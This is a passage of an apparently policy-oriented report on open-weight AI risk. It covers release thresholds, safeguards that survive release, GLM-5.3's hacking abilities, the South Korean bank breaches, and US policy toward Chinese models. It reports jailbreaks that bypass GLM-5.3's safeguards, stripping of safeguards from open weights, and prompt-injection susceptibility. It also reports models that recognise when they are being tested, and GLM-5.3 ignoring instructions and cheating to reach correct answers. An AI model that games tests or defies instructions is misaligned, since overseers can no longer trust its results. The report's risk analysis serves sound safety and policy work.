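Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and every developer considers an increase of three points acceptable. After ten such releases, the best open model scores 70. Nobody has broken the rule, but no developer would have accepted a 30-point increase in a single release. Each release raises the baseline for the next, as Kimi K2 did for gpt-oss.

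Bengio and colleagues raise this objection in the *International AI Safety Report*. OpenAI's researchers do too, and recommend that developers consider the absolute level of risk as well as the increase.

A fixed limit is the best reply. OpenAI had one, and would have had to treat a model that reached High as dangerous even if Kimi K2 had reached High first. But a limit works only if the developer keeps to it when competitors pass it, and if other developers have one too. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of the AI-safety organisation Concordia AI and of Z.ai, suggests that developers also periodically review whether a series of releases has changed how much risk is acceptable.

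Defenders of open release can also reply that one developer's restraint achieves little, since attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K2 if OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss. This is true, but every developer can point to other developers' models in the same way, so the argument supports common rules more than it supports any particular release.

Society's defences may also improve. A model capability that is dangerous today might be tolerable once every DNA supplier screens its orders, so Tse and colleagues want limits to depend partly on how strong such defences are. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well these defences work against AI risks, so developers cannot yet rely on them to offset the risks of more capable models.

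### Protections that survive release

Since users can delete an open model's filters, its protection has to be in the weights themselves or come before the release.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the most promising approach, because a model that never learned the material has to be taught it from scratch. Bengio and colleagues report that this can be ten times as effective against hostile retraining as defences added after training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 study that Casper and O'Brien also worked on. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, and the finished model resisted thousands of steps of retraining on biological threats. Casper and O'Brien acknowledge that the filter also removed many harmless documents, and that the model could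 still answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or paper containing the answer.

OpenAI had less success with filtering. It roughly halved the amount of some biological data in gpt-oss's training, yet the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving the data may not have been enough. Casper and colleagues think results depend on how developers filter, and complain that model cards seldom include the amount removed. Filtering may also suit biology better than cyber security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

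Researchers have also tried to make finished models resist tampering. The inventors of these methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers tested the methods, even the best failed after a few hundred training steps. These independent results are clearly less encouraging, although the two measures are not directly comparable because one step can use many examples. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Casper and colleagues add that even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

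Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken its safeguards by accident. An organisation that adapts a model, as Jacaranda did for Kenyan mothers, should therefore retest the model's safety.

Staged release gives the developer time to find and fix problems before publishing the weights. Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then offered wider access through its API, and published the weights last. After publication, the only remaining benefit of staging is the fixes the developer has already made. Some researchers propose keeping part of a model on the developer's servers permanently. However, attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing part, and users would lose the main benefit of open weights because the developer could cut them off.

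Testing before release protects people only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test of this kind. Tests can also miss dangers, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Zhang says that many developers don't specify what kind of attacker they are testing for, which makes their results hard to compare. A model that doesn't help a lone amateur may still be very useful to a well-funded group. Zhang wants developers to state the assumed attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before they start testing.

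### Three positions on release

| Position | Rule for the most capable models | Main argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free release | The developer decides | Wide access, competition and outside scrutiny | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Release by tier | Stricter tests and narrower access as capability rises | Most models stay open | Somebody must set the tiers, and one leaked copy defeats a restricted download |
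| No open release at the frontier | Approved users get access through a host | The provider can still monitor, correct and withdraw the model | Users depend fully on the provider, and developers elsewhere may publish anyway |

Supporters of free release cite benefits seen in earlier cases, such as local control and adaptation to neglected languages. Even organisations that study the risks accept these benefits. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, calls open-weight systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI".

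In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue for tiered access to models. Most models would stay open, but only verified researchers could download the riskiest ones, much as researchers apply for access to medical databases such as the UK Biobank. The weakness of this plan is that approved researchers can leak a model, as happened with the first Llama. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous to release even to verified researchers.

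Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. Developers may publish a green model in full, must restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. They must base the decision on what people could turn the model into, as OpenAI did. Tse and colleagues also recommend lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. This brings back the problem of the rising baseline, because a model that matches the frontier today will qualify for lighter checks in a year while being just as dangerous. The framework's fixed red lines are meant to prevent this, but how well they work depends largely on where developers draw them. Z.ai helped write the framework and publishes open models, so it has an interest in lines that allow its releases.

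Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, would bar developers from publishing the weights of models at or near the frontier. They rate a system on its capability, its autonomy, the fields in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record, and its highest rating on any of these decides its tier. Independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, would assign the tiers. Toh and Jain argue that safety tests of the original model reveal little about altered copies, and that only whoever hosts a model can still act against people who misuse it.

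Their plan would put every user of the strongest models in the position of Anthropic's customers during the June 2026 shutdown. A verified download would at least give an approved hospital a copy that kept working. Keeping weights closed also stops protecting people if someone steals the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025, but warned that security at some companies might not stop a sophisticated attacker.

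Bengio and colleagues come closest to the middle position. They say that the benefits of openness may outweigh the risks for models too weak to be dangerous, and that developers should evaluate the risks of every open model before releasing it, including what attackers could do by modifying it. They don't settle who should be responsible when somebody modifies a model and causes harm.

A system of tiers seems the most reasonable of the three for the strongest models, if the limits are fixed and someone other than the developer checks the results. It would leave nearly all the models in the earlier cases untouched, including those that Airbnb, Poland and Jacaranda use. But the United States and China would need to agree on it. Their developers publish most of the strongest open models, and withholding a model in one country adds little safety if a similar one comes out in the other.

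### The 2025 judgement in late 2026

OpenAI's conclusion about gpt-oss itself has held up fairly well. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests. Withholding gpt-oss would therefore have denied attackers little, and only briefly. People have published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI expected when it chose to test the worst case.

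The reassurance does not extend to newer models. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber security, down from six to ten months. In biology, OpenAI was treating its closed model ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. CAISI judged the open-weight GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about five months after ChatGPT Agent. General ability is an imperfect guide to biological ability, and OpenAI's High rating was partly a precaution. Still, open models have quite possibly passed the level that OpenAI's researchers showed gpt-oss had not reached.

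Wallace and colleagues expected something like this. They wrote that if progress continued, even small open models might reach High, and developers would then need new protections to keep releasing weights safely. The protections available in 2026 are still unreliable. A developer that asked only OpenAI's second question today would compare its model with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It could reasonably conclude that its model adds very little, even if that model were far more dangerous than gpt-oss.

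## Cyber misuse: Z.ai's GLM models and the South Korean bank breaches

In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale because it was so good at hacking. By the end of August anyone could download GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai that did about as well in one of Anthropic's tests. In October the security company CrowdStrike linked GLM-5.3 and a DeepSeek model to an attacker who had broken into South Korean banks. Open-weight models have given more people access to strong hacking skills, but the attacker in South Korea may not have needed them, and defenders use the same models.

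### How good Mythos Preview was

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish without human help. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning.

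On ExploitBench, a test built on 41 known flaws, Mythos Preview reached the top level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target, for 21 of the flaws. The only other model to reach that level, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did so for two, according to Anthropic. GPT-5.5 might have done better with a bigger budget. The Decoder reports that 123 attempts with it cost about $3,100, or $25 each, while 122 attempts with Mythos Preview cost about $36,400, or $299 each. Epoch AI says both models scored near the maximum on many older tests, so it was easy to miss how much better Mythos Preview was at building exploits.

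### How close GLM-5.3 came

Until August, the best open-weight models were well behind the latest closed models. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but was closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on other tests. CAISI also put its cyber skills near those of Opus 4.6. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, but less reliable. In multi-stage simulated attacks, it often completed the early steps but never finished. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 was also significantly weaker than the latest closed models.

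Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence. It contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security work.

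Several groups have since tested GLM-5.3. In the table, the scores from Z.ai's tests come from a wire report by Baptista and Chen, and the counts from Anthropic's test come from Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Irregular's result comes from AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), and the Japanese result comes from 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

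| Tester | Task | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (CyberGym) | Find flaws in code and confirm they are real | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai (ExploitBench) | Turn known flaws into exploits | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai (timed test) | Attack-development tasks in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Anthropic | Build complete exploits | 50 successes in 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 successes |
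| Irregular | Complete simulated attacks with many stages | 3 of 13, at least once | GLM-5.2: none in a similar test |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Develop exploits | More than twice its predecessor's ability | – |

GLM-5.3 is about as good as Anthropic's best model at finding flaws but clearly worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The gap grew during Z.ai's timed test. In the first two hours, GLM-5.3 finished 105 tasks and Mythos 5 finished 181. In the next four hours, GLM-5.3 finished only 25 more, while Mythos 5 finished another 66.

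Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the older model. If both models had 410 attempts, GLM-5.3 succeeded 12% of the time and Mythos Preview 14%, a difference small enough to be chance. By this measure, an open-weight model had caught up with the model Anthropic withheld in April, but not with the one it released to selected organisations in June.

Irregular's figure of three in 13 needs care because it counts a scenario as solved if the model succeeded even once. If a model succeeds with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is:

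1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. That may be enough for a criminal who can attack many companies, but not for one who gets a single chance before somebody notices. In separate tests, Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions and cheated to reach correct answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A test that checks only the final answer could therefore overrate the model.

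Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in showing that an open one is dangerous. It had the opposite interest in June, when the US government ordered it to restrict Fable 5 and it pointed out that the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. The two claims are compatible because the June claim was about finding flaws, while the later one is about building exploits. The later claim is also supported, at least in part, by CAISI, which called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its assessment of 17 September, and by the Japanese institute, which does not sell models.

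Fasano and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This result matters mainly for people who use GLM-5.3 through an API, since anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, at the short end of the four-to-seven-month lag that UK AISI had estimated from GLM-5.2. Anthropic expected abilities like Mythos Preview's to spread eventually and wanted to give defenders a head start. Members of Project Glasswing used that time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

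A vulnerability stops being useful to attackers only when users have installed the fix. The time defenders have to find it is therefore much shorter than the lag:

days left to find a flaw = lag − days to write the fix − days for users to install it

Suppose the lag is 135 days, the developers take 90 days to fix a flaw, and users take another 30 to install the update. Defenders then have 15 days to find the flaw. If developers and users each took half as long, defenders would have 75 days.

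Writing and delivering fixes is probably the slower part now. Z.ai keeps a public register of flaws found in its own programme. On 18 August it listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects, but details of only 53 were public, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The rest were under embargo, which usually means that the software's developers have not finished dealing with them. (The number says little about GLM-5.3 itself, since security companies and university laboratories submitted most of the findings.)

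A published security fix can help attackers before users install it. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the period after a developer publishes a fix but before it reaches users' computers. With about $1,000 of computing, GLM-5.3 built working exploits against recent releases of the Firefox browser during that period. Mythos Preview had earlier done the same for eight of 18 Firefox fixes, and Anthropic concluded that defenders should install updates faster. A hospital that updates its computers once a quarter gains very little from a four-month head start, whoever finds the flaws.

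Restricting a model also gives some defenders access before others. Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview for months before attackers could get anything similar. A small bank or city government outside the programme got comparable abilities only when GLM-5.3 came out, on the same day attackers did. Withholding a model therefore protects outsiders mainly through the flaws that members find in widely used software. It doesn't protect an outside company's badly configured servers, because Glasswing's members won't examine them.

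### The breaches in South Korea

The first reports of the South Korean breaches appeared on 30 September. By 6 October, at least seven financial institutions had lost the personal data of at least 68,000 people, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). President Lee Jae Myung said there were signs that AI agents had carried out at least some of the attacks, and that people could now use AI "to hack with ease even without specialized skills". *South Korea's Lee says AI appears to have been used* (CNA, 2026) reported that police had opened a full investigation. *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records* (Park, 2026) reported that a week later the Financial Services Commission, the country's financial regulator, raised its count to 16 firms and about 100,000 records. The 16 included banks, savings banks,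 payment companies and cryptocurrency businesses.

Shinhan Bank said the breach affected about 25,000 of its customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89, according to Lee (2026), in *[EXPLAINER] How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*. At Shinhan, the attacker obtained names, phone numbers, annual incomes and loan limits. Some of the records from the 16 firms also contained resident registration numbers, South Korea's national identity numbers, which are harder to change than passwords.

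Demand deposits at the five largest banks also fell 3%, from 675.5 trillion won on 30 September to 655.4 trillion on 11 October, and fixed-term deposits fell by 2.7 trillion won after rising for five months (Park, 2026, *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*). The breaches probably explain some of this, but 30 September was also the end of a quarter, when companies often hold unusual amounts of cash.

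Weak defences gave the attacker an opening. The regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 firms (23%) it had reviewed by 8 October. It now plans to make chief executives and boards more accountable for security.

### How investigators identified the models

Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that uses AI to automate penetration testing, in which security staff try to break into a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and investigators could not tell from the traces alone which model the attacker had chosen.

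CrowdStrike said that the attacker had run ARTEX with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool, but people can connect it to other developers' models, so its use does not mean that a Claude model took part. CrowdStrike had evidence from inside these sessions, which is a much more reliable way to identify a model than the style of an attack.

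It is unclear whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model locally or called it through an API. Local use was possible, since V4.1 Flash needs only four 80-gigabyte accelerators at 4 bits per weight, which rent for roughly $10,000 a month in total. But an API seems more likely. For an attacker switching between models from three developers, paying by the token would be far easier than setting up servers, and xAI appears to offer Grok 4.6 only as a closed model. If the attacker used an API, the company running the model could in principle have noticed the attacks and closed the account, as the developer of a closed model could.

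CrowdStrike described a possible Chinese-speaking attacker who wanted money, but the police had not established whether they were looking for one person or a group. The use of a Chinese tool does not prove that the attacker was Chinese, since anyone can use it. Evidence about one attacker also does not show that the same person broke into all 16 firms. The regulator spoke only of suspected AI attacks.

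Nobody has shown which model did the important work either. Blanco reports that on 6 October Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, wrote that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 in the month or more since its release, and that this weakened the case for banning open models. CrowdStrike's finding, which appeared in the press two days later, makes his claim harder to defend but doesn't refute it, because the model that directed ARTEX was DeepSeek's, which is cheaper and smaller. If a cheap model could get into banks with known deficiencies, the attacker probably did not need the advanced skills that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

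### Whether misuse needs open weights

Criminals and spies have also used closed models. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November 2025 it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the same tool against about 30 targets, including financial institutions, and broken into a few. Smalley described the Korean breaches as the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. That is correct only if none of the earlier attempts on financial institutions succeeded.

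The attackers in both of Anthropic's cases did not need open weights. But because they used a closed model, Anthropic could see what they typed, ban their accounts and warn the victims. If the spies had run a downloaded model, their targets might have had no warning. For the same reason, counts of known incidents are a bad way to compare open and closed models. Developers of closed models can search their records for misuse and publish what they find, while misuse of a downloaded model becomes known only if the attacker leaves traces, as in South Korea.

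The attacker behind the South Korean bank breaches apparently had access to at least one closed model, since Grok 4.6 was among the models in the sessions, though nobody has said how much it helped. Open weights may have made the attack cheaper and reduced the chance of a refusal. CAISI found that even GLM-5.2's original safeguards allowed help with developing exploits. The attack would probably have happened without open weights.

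Lack of skill still limits criminals, too. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that criminals had shown interest in GLM-5.2 within days of its release, but that many of the AI-made exploits researchers had found in real attacks were poor. A researcher told Axios that attackers' ability to use AI at scale lagged behind their desire to do so. The report dates from June, and GLM-5.3 takes less skill to use.

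Open weights matter much more for sexual abuse images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, warned in 2023 that offenders could download everything they needed and make images offline, where no company could detect them. Kapoor and colleagues also judged that open image models clearly add risk. An offender needs only a model without filters that runs on an ordinary computer, not the best one available. Copies of such models have been circulating for years, so withholding a new one would not stop offenders from making these images.

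Closed models have produced such images too. Around the start of 2026, users of Grok's image tool, which runs on xAI's servers, made sexualised pictures of real women and of children. They did not need open weights because xAI's filters were weak. After public protest, xAI restricted the tool for everyone, which a developer cannot do once users have downloaded its model.

These cases suggest that open weights increase risk most when offenders use a model privately, over a long period, for something every responsible provider would block. Hacking only partly fits this description. Much of it looks like ordinary security work, so closed-model providers struggle to block it without also blocking defenders.

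### The defenders' case

In July 2026, Claude's safeguards hampered Hugging Face's investigation of the break-in by two OpenAI models. Its staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own servers. The open-weight model would analyse exploits, and staff could use it without anyone's approval and without sending records of the attack outside the company.

Hugging Face could have got some of this in other ways. GLM-5.2 on another company's servers would probably have refused no more requests, but Hugging Face would have had to send that company records of the break-in, which can contain passwords and customers' data. An organisation that had registered with Anthropic or OpenAI for security work might have met fewer blocks, but it would have needed to register before the attack, because a company in the middle of a break-in has no time to apply. Renting eight H100 chips to run GLM-5.2 costs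 about $650 a day at the rate used above for Kimi K3, and the company can start as soon as it finds the chips.

The example has limits. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and its staff know how to run them, but most victims of a break-in have no such staff. No one has measured how much longer the investigation would have taken without GLM-5.2. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running the model locally must control access, keep logs, test the system and enforce its own rules, work that a provider would otherwise partly do. These controls matter because Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. A model that ignores instructions can do little harm if it only reads copies of log files, but it could do a great deal with access to a bank's live systems.

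South Korean banks have a particular reason to want local models, because regulations require them to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. This makes it hard to use a closed model in another company's data centre. After the breaches, financial authorities considered easing those rules so that banks could use AI to strengthen their defences. A bank that ran an open-weight model inside its own network could use AI on its internal systems without opening a new outside connection.

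Attackers can use the same model, so the benefit to defenders depends on how quickly they act on what it finds. Defenders have an advantage because they can give the model their own source code, network plans and logs, while an outsider has to work much of that out. But an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has not yet fixed. For many of the 130 South Korean firms with known deficiencies, fixing what the regulator has already found would probably do more good than using a better model to look for new flaws.

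## United States policy: support for open weights, pressure on Chinese ones

American companies can still legally download, host and build on Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.3. The US government has supported open weights since 2024, but most of the best open-weight models now come from China. In 2026 American officials accused six Chinese developers of copying American models, and discussed several ways to discourage companies from using Chinese ones. By late November they had neither restricted the Chinese models nor punished the developers for the alleged copying. Most of the measures they discussed would have little effect on models that companies have already downloaded.

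### From American weights in China to Chinese weights in America

In a July 2024 report, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not to restrict them yet. At the time, officials worried about Chinese use of American models. The report's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that rival states could build American weights into military and intelligence systems and get around American controls on chips. NTIA did not know how much this would add to what those states could do anyway. It also saw a benefit, since developing countries with access to American open models might use fewer models from rival states.

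The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad, but exempted published weights. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. China's draft controls of October 2026 use the same threshold, but would require a licence to publish weights. The Trump administration abandoned the American rule in May 2025. In its AI Action Plan that July, it encouraged open models, left developers to decide whether to release them, and told CAISI to test Chinese models for Communist Party views.

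### What the administration did in 2026

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies, most of them Chinese, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training their own models on the answers of American ones. He promised to help American companies detect this and to look for ways to punish it (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). That week the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to allow sanctions on foreigners who extract key features of closed American models. China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless.

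Kimi K3 revived harsher ideas in July. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, which relies on unnamed sources, describes four measures that the administration had considered in 2025 and dropped:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to supply.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese developers.
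- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models, based on its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped all four, but some of them had since left the White House.

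Later in July the administration accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build K3. Kratsios defended ordinary distillation, which developers use to make small, cheap models, and condemned only covert, large-scale copying. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" for companies whose conduct amounts to theft.

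In August the White House drew up a framework under which developers can voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release. It excludes open models and explicitly does not restrict them once released. Kyle Chan of Brookings said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. The framework could not have covered K3 in any case, because it relies on developers wanting the US government's goodwill.

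In September, three security agencies published an advisory on distillation. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The same month, Reuters found that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed federal regulations.

In November the Treasury and the White House science office were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, says disclosure would discourage use of the models while avoiding new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support within the administration. Airbnb said its AI "runs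 overwhelmingly on US-origin models", although its chief executive had said a year earlier that the company relied a lot on Qwen.

American officials and politicians give three reasons for acting against Chinese models: that their developers copied American models, that the models are insecure or politically slanted, and that American companies will come to depend on them. These reasons call for different measures, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

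### Whether Chinese developers copied American models

The most detailed accusation is in the September advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the government's civilian cybersecurity agency), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies write that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

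According to the agencies, the companies reached American models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers, and switched automatically to another route when an American company blocked one. MiniMax tried to use hidden instructions to make Anthropic's Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product.

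Some distillation quite likely took place. OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar accusations in February, and although both compete with the Chinese developers, they also have the records of who used their models. Distillation's importance to the Chinese models is much less certain. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six companies' work, but parts of their account are hard to reconcile with each other.

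The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a dozen American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but their list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, so the original version could have used older models on the list, such as GPT-4o, but not those two. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose licence lets anyone use it.

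The claim about Fable 5 and K3 has a similar problem. Before K3 went on sale on 16 July, Fable 5 had been available for about three days in June and 15 in July. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, a supporter of open models, who concluded from the timing that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot denies distilling K3 from any other model. The agencies repeated the accusation in September, after Lambert's comment, and wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data. Eighteen days is far too short to train a model of K3's size from scratch but could be long enough to train it on Fable 5's answers in a final stage.

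The volume of data doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose a developer took 10 billion tokens from American models and trained on 36 trillion in total, as Alibaba did for Qwen3-32B:

10 billion ÷ 36 trillion ≈ 0.03%

Such a small share could still matter a great deal if the developer used it to teach the model to reason or write code, because later training stages need few examples. Poland's team used only about 77,000 examples to teach PLLuM to follow requests. But the share would not replace the rest of the training or the chips it requires.

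If the accusation is true, it justifies action against the developers more clearly than action against Airbnb. The agencies direct their main advice to American AI companies, urging them to look for suspicious patterns of use, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altered answers would also mislead honest customers suspected by mistake. Chan told O'Brien that illicit requests would be very hard to pick out from the mass of ordinary ones.

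*Regulate, Don't Ban* also objects to using national security powers to protect a company's intellectual property. Anthropic could instead file a complaint with the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can keep infringing products out of the American market. Anthropic would then have to produce its evidence, and Moonshot could respond to it.

### Security weaknesses and political slant

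CAISI has published five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025, which a former head of AI diplomacy at the State Department summarises in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. One DeepSeek model complied with all of CAISI's requests for help with hacking and online scams, such as hijacking webcams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Chinese models also repeated Communist Party positions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and did so more with each new generation.

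CAISI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page. In its September 2025 evaluation, agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were about 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions.

These weaknesses harm different people. A model that helps with scams endangers the scammers' victims, but a company that uses it for customer support loses little. Prompt injection endangers the company itself. For example, if a guest hides an instruction in a message to Airbnb's assistant, a vulnerable model might follow it, and the damage would depend on what the assistant is allowed to do. Running the model on American servers keeps the data out of China but does not help with either problem.

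Political slant matters a great deal when a model is used in a search engine or a school, but hardly at all when it summarizes support calls. Companies can also reduce the slant by retraining the model. Thomson Reuters, the Canadian company that owns the Reuters news agency, told Reuters that it had "substantially retrained" its version of Qwen to meet its standards for accuracy and neutrality, though no one outside the company has vouched for the result.

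The closest thing to evidence of hidden behaviour is CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt mentioned topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This is a relative increase, such as from 20% to 30%. A programmer would have no reason to expect it, and ordinary tests would probably miss it. But the finding concerns one model from January 2025, and it isn't evidence of a deliberate backdoor, because the flaws could be a side effect of training the model to avoid these topics. CrowdStrike later signed the industry letter against restricting open weights.

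There is therefore a strong case for testing Chinese models, but a weak one for assuming that they all contain traps. According to the former official, CAISI tested DeepSeek R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. In 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of K3 within days. The official estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.

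### The fear of long-term dependence

The two House chairmen who investigated Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash are most concerned about dependence on Chinese models. In their November report for the House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China, they note that China's State Council has ordered the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The chairmen compare these models to drones from the Chinese company DJI, which became standard equipment for American police forces and farmers before the US government restricted new ones.

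This is reasonable evidence of what Beijing wants, but weaker evidence that the strategy will work with open weights. A police force that replaces its drones has to buy new ones, whereas DoorDash expected it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

The supply of new models is a more serious worry, since Beijing may soon be able to stop the best ones by withholding licences. But if the United States banned Chinese models, American companies would immediately lose a supply that they might otherwise lose later. Better American open models would reduce the danger without cutting off that supply. Both the chairmen's first group of recommendations and the September bill aim to produce such models.

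### What each measure would do about existing copies

| Measure | Who would have to comply | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on use | All American companies, perhaps individuals too | Running them becomes illegal, but officials would struggle to find them |
| Entity List | Anyone who supplies the listed developer | Little or none |
| Procurement rules | Federal agencies and their contractors | They must find the copies and remove them from government work |
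| Liability for hosts | Companies that sell access to the models | Hosts would probably drop the models; private copies keep running |
| Testing as a condition of market access | Developers, and in practice hosts and software sellers | A failed test can stop sales but not private use |
| Disclosure | Companies that use the models | Companies may keep them but must report them |

A ban would have the widest reach but would be the hardest option to enforce, because anyone can rename a copy of K3, retrain it and build it into a product, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5. Law-abiding companies would probably stop using such models, but criminals would keep using them. The former official expects a ban to fail for this reason and thinks that, without published evidence, it would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

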